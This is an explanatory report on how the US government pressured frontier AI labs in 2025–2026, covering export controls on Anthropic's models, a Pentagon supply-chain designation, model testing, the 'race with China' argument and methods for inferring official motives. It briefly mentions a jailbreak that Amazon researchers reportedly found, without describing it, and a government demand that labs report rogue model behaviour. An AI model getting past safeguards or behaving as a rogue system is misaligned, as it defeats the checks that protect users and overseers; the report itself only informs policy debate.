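# US government pressure on frontier AI labs: competition with China or concern for safety?

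## What the government has done to AI labs and the reasons it gives

Since January 2025 the US government has both loosened and tightened its control over the companies that build the country's most capable artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump returned to office promising to free them from regulation so that the United States would stay ahead of China, and on his first day he repealed the federal order that required developers to share safety test results. In June 2026 he signed an order that still attributed American leadership to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Ten days later, the Commerce Department told one of those companies, Anthropic, that it needed a licence to provide its two newest models to any foreign person. Anthropic could not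 sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The shutdown lasted 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

The government would be unlikely to treat one of its own leading companies this way if it wanted only to beat China, and it is hard to see why it began by repealing the testing rules if its main worry was dangerous models. Officials have given several kinds of reason, and the labs and outside critics have proposed others.

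### The labs and the agencies

A frontier lab is a company that builds the most capable general AI models. The three most important are Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta and xAI (now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX) also build large models and have signed agreements with the government. Nvidia, a supplier rather than a frontier lab, designs the chips that most labs use to train and run their systems, and much of US policy on China concerns its sales.

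Pressure on a lab means any government act that makes it do, stop or disclose something, from a formal order to a phone call. Several offices apply it. The White House issues executive orders, and since October 2026 it has also had a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

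Within the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests AI models. The Pentagon, which the administration now also calls the Department of War, buys AI and decides which suppliers it trusts. The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own. It is part of the Pentagon, but the director of national intelligence also oversees it.

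Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned Wall Street about models that find and exploit software flaws faster than people can, and he became a key negotiator after Commerce acted against Anthropic, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). Congress writes the statutes under which all these agencies act, and the courts decide whether an agency has gone beyond them.

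Government bodies can have different motives for the same decision. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reports that labs now negotiate with a host of agencies that are "sometimes at odds". In early 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a risk to national security, yet Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use the company's Mythos model in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Several people were involved in the June licence requirement. Amazon's researchers reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon's chief executive took the finding to Bessent, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter to Anthropic. Each of them may have had a different concern, so there may be more than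 one reason for the requirement.

### The tools

An export control requires a government licence before a technology goes to certain foreign places or persons. Commerce wrote its best-known AI controls for chips and computing hardware. The law also covers deemed exports, in which giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as sending it abroad. For an AI model, this rule can cover a company's own foreign employees and contractors, and any internal software that passes their requests to the model, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* explains. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence requirement without publishing a rule, by sending an "is informed" letter that tells one exporter a particular product now needs a licence. Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about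 chips for China, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's briefing *License to model* (2026).

A supply-chain risk designation is a finding that a supplier endangers government systems, and it bars the supplier from some or all federal work. The scope of Anthropic's designation is disputed. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), the company replied that the statute applies only to the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts.

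The government can also put pressure on AI labs through the terms of its contracts. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic later asked that the permitted uses of Claude exclude fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans, and the dispute led to the designation. HSF Kramer reports that the administration has since proposed terms for all federal AI purchases that would let the government use the tools as it likes.

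Under agreements with the labs, CAISI tests models for the government before the public can use them. OpenAI and Anthropic made their agreements in 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Trump's June order added a second arrangement, under which a developer may give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before other selected partners receive it. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to qualify. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

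Informal requests have no legal force of their own. The administration reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 model. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the administration also asked labs to pause research that might help break encryption. The NSA has disputed that it is slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*), but it did not say whether it had made the request (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*).

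Labs may refuse a request or decline a voluntary test, but the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, argues that they know they could face legal and financial backlash if they do. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, came close to confirming this at a House hearing. According to S&P Global, he said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". At the same hearing, Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat, complained that major policy increasingly takes the form of private letters to single companies.

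The labs' public promises are another of these informal methods. In September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). By December the companies had a deadline of the 31st to hire their auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

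Legislation would apply to every lab equally, but so far it has only been proposed. By December 2026, members of Congress had introduced three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider one of them, the MONITOR Act, effectively a formal version of what the administration already does.

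### Safety and security

Officials give two kinds of reasons for pressuring AI labs, and public debate often conflates them. Safety reasons concern accidents, criminal misuse, or people losing control of AI systems, and would apply even if the United States had no foreign rival. In October 2026, for example, the Super Intelligence Force told labs to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

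A security rationale is a concern that hostile actors will steal models, spy, or attack national systems. VandeHei reports that one fear behind the NSA's approach to the labs was that China could steal their mathematical work and use it to break encryption. But a security rationale does not by itself show that rivalry with China motivated a decision, because the same concern could apply to Russian or Iranian intelligence services.

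Some dangers involve both safety and competition with China. Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found weaknesses in widely used computer systems that human researchers had missed for decades. A criminal gang could use that ability to attack a hospital, or Chinese intelligence could use it to attack a power grid. The June order addresses both threats. One section directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, and the statement of purpose refers to theft by "adversaries" without naming China.

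The order also covers fewer risks than the labs themselves include in safety. According to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside tests two days before the Commerce letter. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under the June order, a model qualifies for review based only on its cyber abilities.

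The reported reasons for a single act can differ. Anthropic understood the June letter to be about a jailbreak and complained that it lacked specific details. The news site Semafor reported that officials were also worried that an entity linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic answered that the administration had never raised this with the company, according to Newstex's *Anthropic's Mythos ban exposes AI regulation's fault lines*.

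### Other explanations

Retaliation is one of four further explanations that involve neither China nor safety. CEPA, a foreign-policy institute, sees a pattern in which the administration increases pressure each time Anthropic refuses a request. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who now sits on the Super Intelligence Force, publicly called Amodei "a liar" with "a god-complex". In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one of the Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but an appeals court upheld the other in September, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Retaliation is a weaker explanation for why OpenAI, which had made a deal with the Pentagon, also had to hold back a model.

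Another motive is a wish to control the technology. HSF Kramer interprets the events of 2026 as the government's attempt to gain "unfettered access" to AI for its own use, including in war, while limiting what foreigners can have. The contract terms are the best evidence for this because they concern how the government may use a model, not how dangerous the model is to others.

Industry lobbying may have prevented some government pressure on the labs. Trump was due to sign a broader version of the June order on 21 May but cancelled the signing, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Trump said the draft would get in the way of the American lead over China (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The two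 accounts are compatible, because a lobbyist can stop a rule by persuading a president that it would help China.

The last is electoral politics. The September meeting at the White House took place five weeks before the midterm elections. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the meeting was an attempt to answer Americans' fears about AI, and that it came amid opposition to new data centers from voters of both parties.

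### Main acts, October 2022 to December 2026

The chip rules of 2022, 2023 and January 2025 appear under their dates of publication in the Federal Register.

- 13 October 2022: Commerce restricts exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- 25 October 2023: Commerce tightens the chip rules.
- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden orders developers of powerful models to share safety-test results with the government.
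- August 2024: OpenAI and Anthropic agree to government testing of their models.
- 15 January 2025: Commerce publishes a worldwide licensing system for AI chips.
- 20 January 2025: Trump repeals Biden's order.
- April 2025: Commerce requires a licence for Nvidia's H20 chip in China.
- May 2025: Commerce drops the worldwide licensing system.
- June 2025: Commerce renames the AI Safety Institute as CAISI.
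- July 2025: The White House publishes its AI action plan; the administration agrees to allow H20 sales; the Pentagon awards contracts to four labs.
- December 2025: Trump allows sales of Nvidia's stronger H200 chip to China and signs an order against state AI laws.
- 27 February 2026: Trump tells agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announces the supply-chain designation.
- 9 March 2026: Anthropic sues in two federal courts.
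- 26 March 2026: A federal judge temporarily blocks the designation and Trump's directive.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.
- 21 May 2026: Trump calls off the signing of an order on frontier models.
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs a scaled-back order with voluntary reviews.
- 12 June 2026: Commerce imposes export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
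- 25 June 2026: News outlets report the request that OpenAI stagger GPT-5.6.
- 26 June 2026: The government lets a limited set of vetted users return to Mythos 5.
- 30 June 2026: Commerce lifts the controls on both models.
- 23 July 2026: House members of both parties propose the FRONTIER Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
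- August 2026: A California federal court rules for Anthropic on one designation.
- 25 September 2026: A federal appeals court upholds the other designation.
- 29 September 2026: Trump and six company leaders sign the voluntary accord.
- 4 October 2026: Trump creates the Super Intelligence Force.
- Early December 2026: The NSA urges an immediate upgrade of encryption; members of Congress present the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act.
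- 5 December 2026: OpenAI and Anthropic announce that they have found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.
- 8 December 2026: The NSA responds publicly to reports that it asked labs to pause code-breaking research.

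## The argument that AI is a race with China

When Trump called off the signing in May 2026 because the draft order would hurt the American lead over China, he was relying on an argument that has shaped US policy on AI under two presidents. It has four premises:

- Advanced AI will give the country that has it a decisive economic or military advantage.
- A small lead can become permanent.
- China is trying to win.
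- If the United States holds back, China will not, so American restraint hands China the lead.

Anyone who accepts all four has a reason to resist almost any rule that slows an American lab. People who doubt that a small lead can become permanent may still want to compete with China, but they have much less reason to treat a few months' delay as a disaster.

### The case for the premises

Most versions of the argument concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all mental tasks, or superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, sets out one of the fullest versions in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He uses the 1991 Gulf War as an example of a decisive military advantage. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition was some 20 to 30 years ahead in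 technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people, compared with an estimated 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead. Aschenbrenner expects automated scientists to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. On that assumption, a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq.

Whether a lead would last depends on how far AI can speed up AI research. Amodei wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had come close to the performance of American models at lower cost. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI. He thought they could then use it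 to build still better AI, which might turn a temporary lead into "a durable advantage". Aschenbrenner is more confident and thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if progress is fast enough.

Some observers doubt both claims. The writer Dan Wang, whose 2025 letter the Lowy Institute discusses, thinks Chinese labs could follow closely behind American ones, as other countries did with the atomic bomb. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out that in 2025 the most popular model in Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month. But those brief leads were between commercial products that people had built, so they are weak evidence about a period in which AI does most of the research, unless ideas keep leaking between labs as quickly as they do now.

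The early texts contain little direct evidence that China is trying to win. Aschenbrenner writes that he does "not know the intentions" of the Chinese Communist Party, and he bases his forecast on what China could do rather than on what it was doing in 2024. He expects the party to make an enormous effort once it understands what AGI would mean. He writes that China could catch up by building power capacity quickly, since in ten years it added roughly as much as the United States has in total, and by stealing the key algorithms from poorly guarded American labs.

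Aschenbrenner also thinks a treaty would fail, because either side could gain a decisive advantage by secretly breaking it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a voluntary pause is implausible, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and neither side could verify that the other had stopped. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026), a US defence-policy institute, adds that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. That is a good reason to demand inspections, but it is weaker evidence that China would not want an agreement, because its leaders have their own reasons to fear losing control of AI.

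According to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, advocates of racing usually claim that China would race whatever the United States did. If that is true, American restraint achieves nothing, but if it is false, the United States could persuade China to race by racing itself.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of how such a race affects safety. The competing teams could be companies or countries. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first.

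The winner's AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, with e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is. Both begin with total safety, so each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises to about 51%, which adds 0.01 to its expected value. The cut also creates a 1% chance of disaster in the half of cases the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. Because the gain is larger than the loss, the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same.

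As both teams cut safety further, victory becomes less valuable because it more often ends in disaster. They stop benefiting from further cuts at s = 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. The chance of disaster is then 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, half of what it would be if both kept to total safety. In general, teams that know nothing about capabilities settle at s = μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or at total safety if that figure is above 1.

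The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster for μ = 1:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Hostility between teams makes them more willing to take risks, because each loses more if a rival succeeds. Adding teams usually has a similar effect, because each team is less likely to win by being careful and so has less to lose by taking risks. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, because then only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others.

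The effect of information is less intuitive. A team that knows nothing about capabilities, including its own, behaves as if it were average. Once it learns that it is weak, it cuts its precautions to catch up. If everyone's capability is public, the leader bases its safety level on the size of its lead. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and e = 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake it by dropping to just below 0.3, and would prefer that risk to losing. The leader can prevent this only by dropping to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. With a lead of 0.8, it could keep a safety level of 0.8 without being overtaken.

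This last result supports part of the case for racing. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to lead by two years instead of two months so that it can use some of that time for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment. But in the model, the relevant lead is over the nearest rival, whatever its nationality. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) argues that the actual race to AGI is "between predominantly US-headquartered companies". If so, a long lead over China would not by itself make an American lab cautious while another American lab was close behind.

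The model also does not include a government. The US government could require a minimum level of safety from every lab in the country, which would remove much of the pressure on them to undercut one another on safety. It could not impose the same minimum on Chinese labs, so the rule would reduce the US lead over China. How much that matters depends on the size of the lead and on whether China is racing for the same goal.

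### Three policies from one argument

People who accept the race argument have used it to support at least three policies. Acceleration means speeding up US labs, mainly by removing rules. Denial means keeping the labs' technology, and the chips it depends on, from China. Mobilisation means putting the labs at the US government's disposal.

The White House's July 2025 action plan, "Winning the Race", favoured acceleration and called for removing barriers to innovation (Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). After DeepSeek's success, David Sacks said that Trump had been right to repeal Biden's testing order because the order "hamstrung American AI companies". *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Yi-Ling Liu, Transformer, 2026) describes a similar campaign against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests. A website funded by the investment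 firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that framing AI as a race has led the United States to sacrifice domestic regulation. By the autumn of 2026, Trump was using the same argument against a slowdown, according to a summary of *The Guardian* by the Chinese news site Guancha (2026).

Amodei argues that only well-enforced export controls can stop China from getting millions of chips. He defends the controls even though he also expects American companies to compete hard. Keeping AI technology from China can also mean more pressure on the labs. Aschenbrenner wants the government to lock them down so that China cannot steal their algorithms or finished models.

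The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) with a first recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The original Manhattan Project was the secret project that built the atomic bomb. Under the plan, the executive branch would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-center companies. The defense secretary would give AI supplies a "DX rating", which requires companies to fill those orders first. All 12 commissioners approved the report. One of them, Jacob Helberg, later became an under secretary of state in the Trump administration.

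People cite the race with China both to restrict chip exports and to defend them. Amodei invokes it to argue for keeping chips away from China, but Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" when he defended chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Sacks has also argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to develop its own. For Sacks, winning means that the world uses American technology, while for Amodei it means that China lacks the most powerful AI during a critical period. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AGI is not imminent, the case for keeping chips from China is weaker.

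Saying that the government put pressure on a lab "because of China" therefore explains little. Acceleration would explain why Trump cancelled a safety order, denial would explain a licence requirement for foreign users, and mobilisation would explain a demand that the military be free to use a model as it likes. If any of the three counts as evidence for the explanation, almost nothing the government does to a lab could count against it.

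Hendrycks and colleagues accept that superintelligence could bring a "strategic monopoly" but oppose racing to get it. A Manhattan Project for AI would need a huge computing site that satellites could easily see, and they think China would sabotage it rather than accept permanent American dominance. They propose that each side openly threaten to disable any such attempt by the other, an arrangement they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Two months earlier, Wang, a co-author, had placed a newspaper advertisement telling Trump "America Must Win the AI War". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds deterrence promising because it would slow both sides down. But if labs became very hard to hack or sabotage, the threat would depend on missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

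### Whether China is in the race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could do harm even if no race existed, by encouraging developers to cut corners and making cooperation harder. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

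The United States has misjudged a rival in this way before. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on closing this "missile gap". In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The United States was ahead, but it still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

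A smaller episode at OpenAI follows the same pattern. In 2017 Sam Altman, a co-founder and now its chief executive, reportedly warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. According to Liu, one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The comparison with the missile gap is imperfect, because the Soviet Union hid its missiles, while outsiders can test many Chinese models for themselves. The main dispute about China is over what its leaders want.

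The Chinese government's published plans mostly concern wide adoption. The AI+ Initiative, which Liu calls China's most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry to help the economy and cope with an ageing population. It does not mention AGI or superintelligence. In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies are mostly running "several different AI races", including one to make models more efficient. He acknowledged that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI.

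Spending and chip use are better evidence than official statements, which a government can tailor to foreign readers. Liu finds no concerted effort by Beijing to centralise computing power, as a state project to build AGI by the American method would require. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion from investors and its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. A small secret programme could escape notice, but if Amodei is right that the most powerful AI requires millions of chips, a full Chinese effort would be hard to hide.

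Liu and Ó hÉigeartaigh are co-authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Liu also discloses that Transformer's main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks. On the other side, Wang's company sold AI to the Pentagon, and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund soon after his essay appeared. None of these interests is evidence of what China is doing. The available evidence suggests that Beijing has not made superintelligence a national priority, but it cannot rule out a change of plan, and Aschenbrenner's argument requires only that China would change course once the stakes became obvious.

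American officials could be sincerely motivated by a belief about China even if that belief is false. Biden's senior officials told Axios in private that keeping China from winning mattered more than any other concern about AI, even though the same administration had required labs to report safety tests. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, leading members of both parties spoke of beating China. Officials who believe in the race may also make it more real. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that China may feel compelled to join if the American story takes hold. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its action plan. A Chinese participant pointed out that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

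Aschenbrenner would also negotiate with China, but only once it was clear that the United States would win. He argues that China would then have no better option, and that Washington could offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that China would wait that long.

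## How to infer a government's motive from what it does

An official who mentions China when announcing an action against an AI lab might be pursuing acceleration, denial or mobilisation, or might mention China only because few people in Washington will object. Officials choose public reasons that judges will find lawful and that voters and allies will accept. The stated reason may still be true, but if officials would have given it whether or not it was true, it is only weak evidence of their motive.

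A well-documented example is from 2018, when Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross added a citizenship question to the 2020 census. The only reason he gave was that the Justice Department wanted the data to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. States and campaign groups sued, and the government had to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material to the court record.

According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), Ross began working to add the question about a week after taking office, and nothing suggested that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted it but saw his own task as finding "the best rationale". The director first approached the Department of Homeland Security and an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights division showed interest only after Ross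 himself contacted the attorney general, and Commerce staff contributed heavily to the division's letter of request.

Five of the nine Supreme Court justices concluded that the stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census "seems to have been contrived". The administration dropped the question five days later, according to *The Supreme Court Temporarily Blocks Citizenship Question on the 2020 Census* (Schwartz and Hayes, 2019).

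The ruling does not require officials to disclose every motive. The justices accepted that politics, public relations and national security routinely affect decisions without appearing in the official explanation. They objected because the only reason Ross gave seemed to be a pretext, a stated reason that did not influence the decision. Justice Thomas, who dissented on this point with two colleagues, warned that political opponents can easily accuse an administration of hidden motives. The same caution applies to AI policy, where labs, their competitors and their critics all have an interest in how the public understands the government's motives.

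Secrecy makes motives harder to infer. If a search would probably have found something, failing to find it is evidence that it does not exist. TASO's *Process tracing briefing* gives the example of feeling for change in a pocket. But outsiders would usually see no trace of a classified warning about Chinese spies even if one existed. Their failure to find one is therefore almost no evidence against a security motive, and an official's hint that one exists is only weak evidence for that motive.

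### How courts and political scientists test motives

In 1971 the board of Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb with 27 black residents out of 64,000, refused to rezone land for 190 subsidised homes that would probably have been racially integrated. The developer and several individuals sued. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp* (1977) lists the evidence that can reveal a discriminatory motive:

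- the effect of the decision
- its historical background
- the sequence of events that led up to it
- departures from normal procedure
- departures from the standards that officials usually apply
- what officials said or wrote at the time.

The justices found no proof of a racial motive. The village had zoned the area for single-family houses since 1959, the request went through the usual procedures, and the official minutes dealt almost entirely with zoning. If the village had suddenly changed the zoning when it learned of the plan, the justices wrote, "we would have a far different case". An agency's treatment of an AI lab is harder to compare with its normal practice, because many of the tools are new and there is little normal practice.

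A motive can also be present without changing the outcome. In *Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of an untenured Ohio teacher who lost his job after telling a radio station about a memo on how teachers should dress. The school board cited both the call, which the Constitution protected as free speech, and his obscene gestures to students. The Court held that Doyle had to show that the call was a motivating factor, but the board could still win by showing that it would have let him go even without the call.

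The second step is to determine whether the decision would have been different but for the motive, which lawyers call a but-for test. When the motive is competition with China, the question is whether officials would have treated the lab the same way if the United States had no Chinese rival.

These legal rules also determine which side loses when the evidence is unclear, since a court can't leave the question open as a historian can. Court rulings on the government's motives, including the conflicting ones about Anthropic, may therefore depend partly on which side had to prove what.

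Political scientists use process tracing to test explanations of an event against detailed evidence of how it came about. Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) distinguishes four tests. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) classifies them by whether an explanation must pass to be true and whether passing is enough to confirm it. The examples below concern the claim that officials restricted an AI model because of China.

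| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example of a clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | It becomes slightly more likely | It becomes slightly less likely | An official mentions China in a speech |
| Hoop | It remains possible | It is false | Officials believed before they acted that China could benefit from the model |
| Smoking gun | It is true | It becomes somewhat less likely | A memo written before the decision recommends the restriction to keep the model from China |
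| Doubly decisive | It is true and its rivals are false | It is false | Complete internal records show that China was the only reason anyone considered |

In practice, the evidence is rarely this clear. Mahoney, another political scientist, points out that a hoop or smoking-gun test becomes a straw-in-the-wind test if there is considerable doubt about the evidence. For example, an anonymous report of an incriminating memo is much weaker evidence than the memo itself.

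Several weaker clues can sometimes settle a question together. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse's trainer dies from a blow to the head. Holmes rules out one suspect because he could not have drugged the stable boy's dinner, and the trainer could not have struck such a blow himself, so only the horse is left. This method works only if the list of suspects is complete. It also works less well for motives, because a government can have several at once.

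### Six questions to ask of each case

The legal factors and the process-tracing tests suggest six questions about any act of pressure on a lab. In the table, "China" means a wish to deny technology to China or to mobilise a lab against it. It does not include a policy of acceleration, because we would expect that to lead to less pressure. "Security" covers hostile actors from any country.

| Question | China | Safety | Security | Retaliation |
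|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened just before? | A Chinese advance, or signs of Chinese access to a model | An accident, a failed test or a dangerous new ability | A theft, a break-in or an intelligence warning | The lab refused a request, sued or criticised officials |
| Who was targeted and who was spared? | All labs whose technology would help China | All labs with equally dangerous models | Labs with weak protection or a role in sensitive systems | One lab, but not similar rivals with better political relations |
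| Does the tool fit the stated danger? | It limits Chinese access or gives the US state more use of the model | It tests or repairs the model, or limits harmful uses by anyone | It improves protection or screens users and staff | It damages parts of the business that have nothing to do with the danger |
| What ended the pressure? | The lab blocked Chinese access or agreed to government use | The lab fixed the fault or passed a test | The lab closed the security gap | The lab apologised or gave way on something else |
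| Did officials accept costs for the stated aim? | They gave up sales to China or risked a dispute with Beijing | They let American progress slow down | They put up with delays and less convenient tools | They paid to hurt the lab, but not to reduce the danger |
| Do private accounts match public ones? | Officials also discussed China in private | Technical staff raised the danger before the decision | Officials received a warning before the decision | Officials privately complained about the lab's conduct or politics |

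The order of events can mislead when many things happen close together. If notable Chinese models appear every month, almost any US action will come soon after one. A link between a model and an action is more convincing if officials knew about the model and had not already started preparing the action. For example, the Justice Department requested the census citizenship question before Ross announced it, but months after he had begun working on it.

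Comparing labs is useful only if they posed a similar danger. An agency might restrict one company because only that company's model could do serious harm. The Mt. Healthy board declined to rehire nine other teachers, but we can infer little about Doyle's case from that without knowing their records. The best comparison is with a lab that had an equally capable model and better relations with the administration. The government's requirements also need to be separated from the company's response. Anthropic's shutdown in June 2026, for example, went further than the licence requirement.

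Wang (2026) argues that different causes usually leave different features in their outcomes, which is a reason to examine the policy tool a government chooses. A limit on foreign users, for example, fits a safety motive poorly because it would not prevent Americans from misusing a model. But the poor fit may come from the law rather than from a hidden motive, since Commerce already has the power to require export licences, while Congress has not passed a licensing law for dangerous models. Refusing to consider a better tool reveals more about motive, as when the Justice Department declined to discuss other ways of getting citizenship data, which suggested that it did not care much about the data.

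The way pressure ends can show what officials wanted. If they lift a restriction once a lab has repaired a flaw, the flaw probably mattered to them, but if they lift it because the lab drops a lawsuit, they were probably using the flaw as leverage. Other endings reveal very little. The Trump administration gave up on adding a citizenship question to the 2020 census after it lost in court, but its own deadline for the census form had also just passed.

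A government's sacrifices are evidence of its motives, because people are less willing to make sacrifices for an aim they do not care about. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders can show other countries that they are serious. They can sink costs, for example by paying to mobilise troops, or tie their hands with a public commitment that would hurt them politically to abandon. Leaders never bluff in Fearon's model, though he recognises that this does not hold in every real case. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, finds that bluffing is possible when a single act both sinks costs and ties hands, as mobilisation does.

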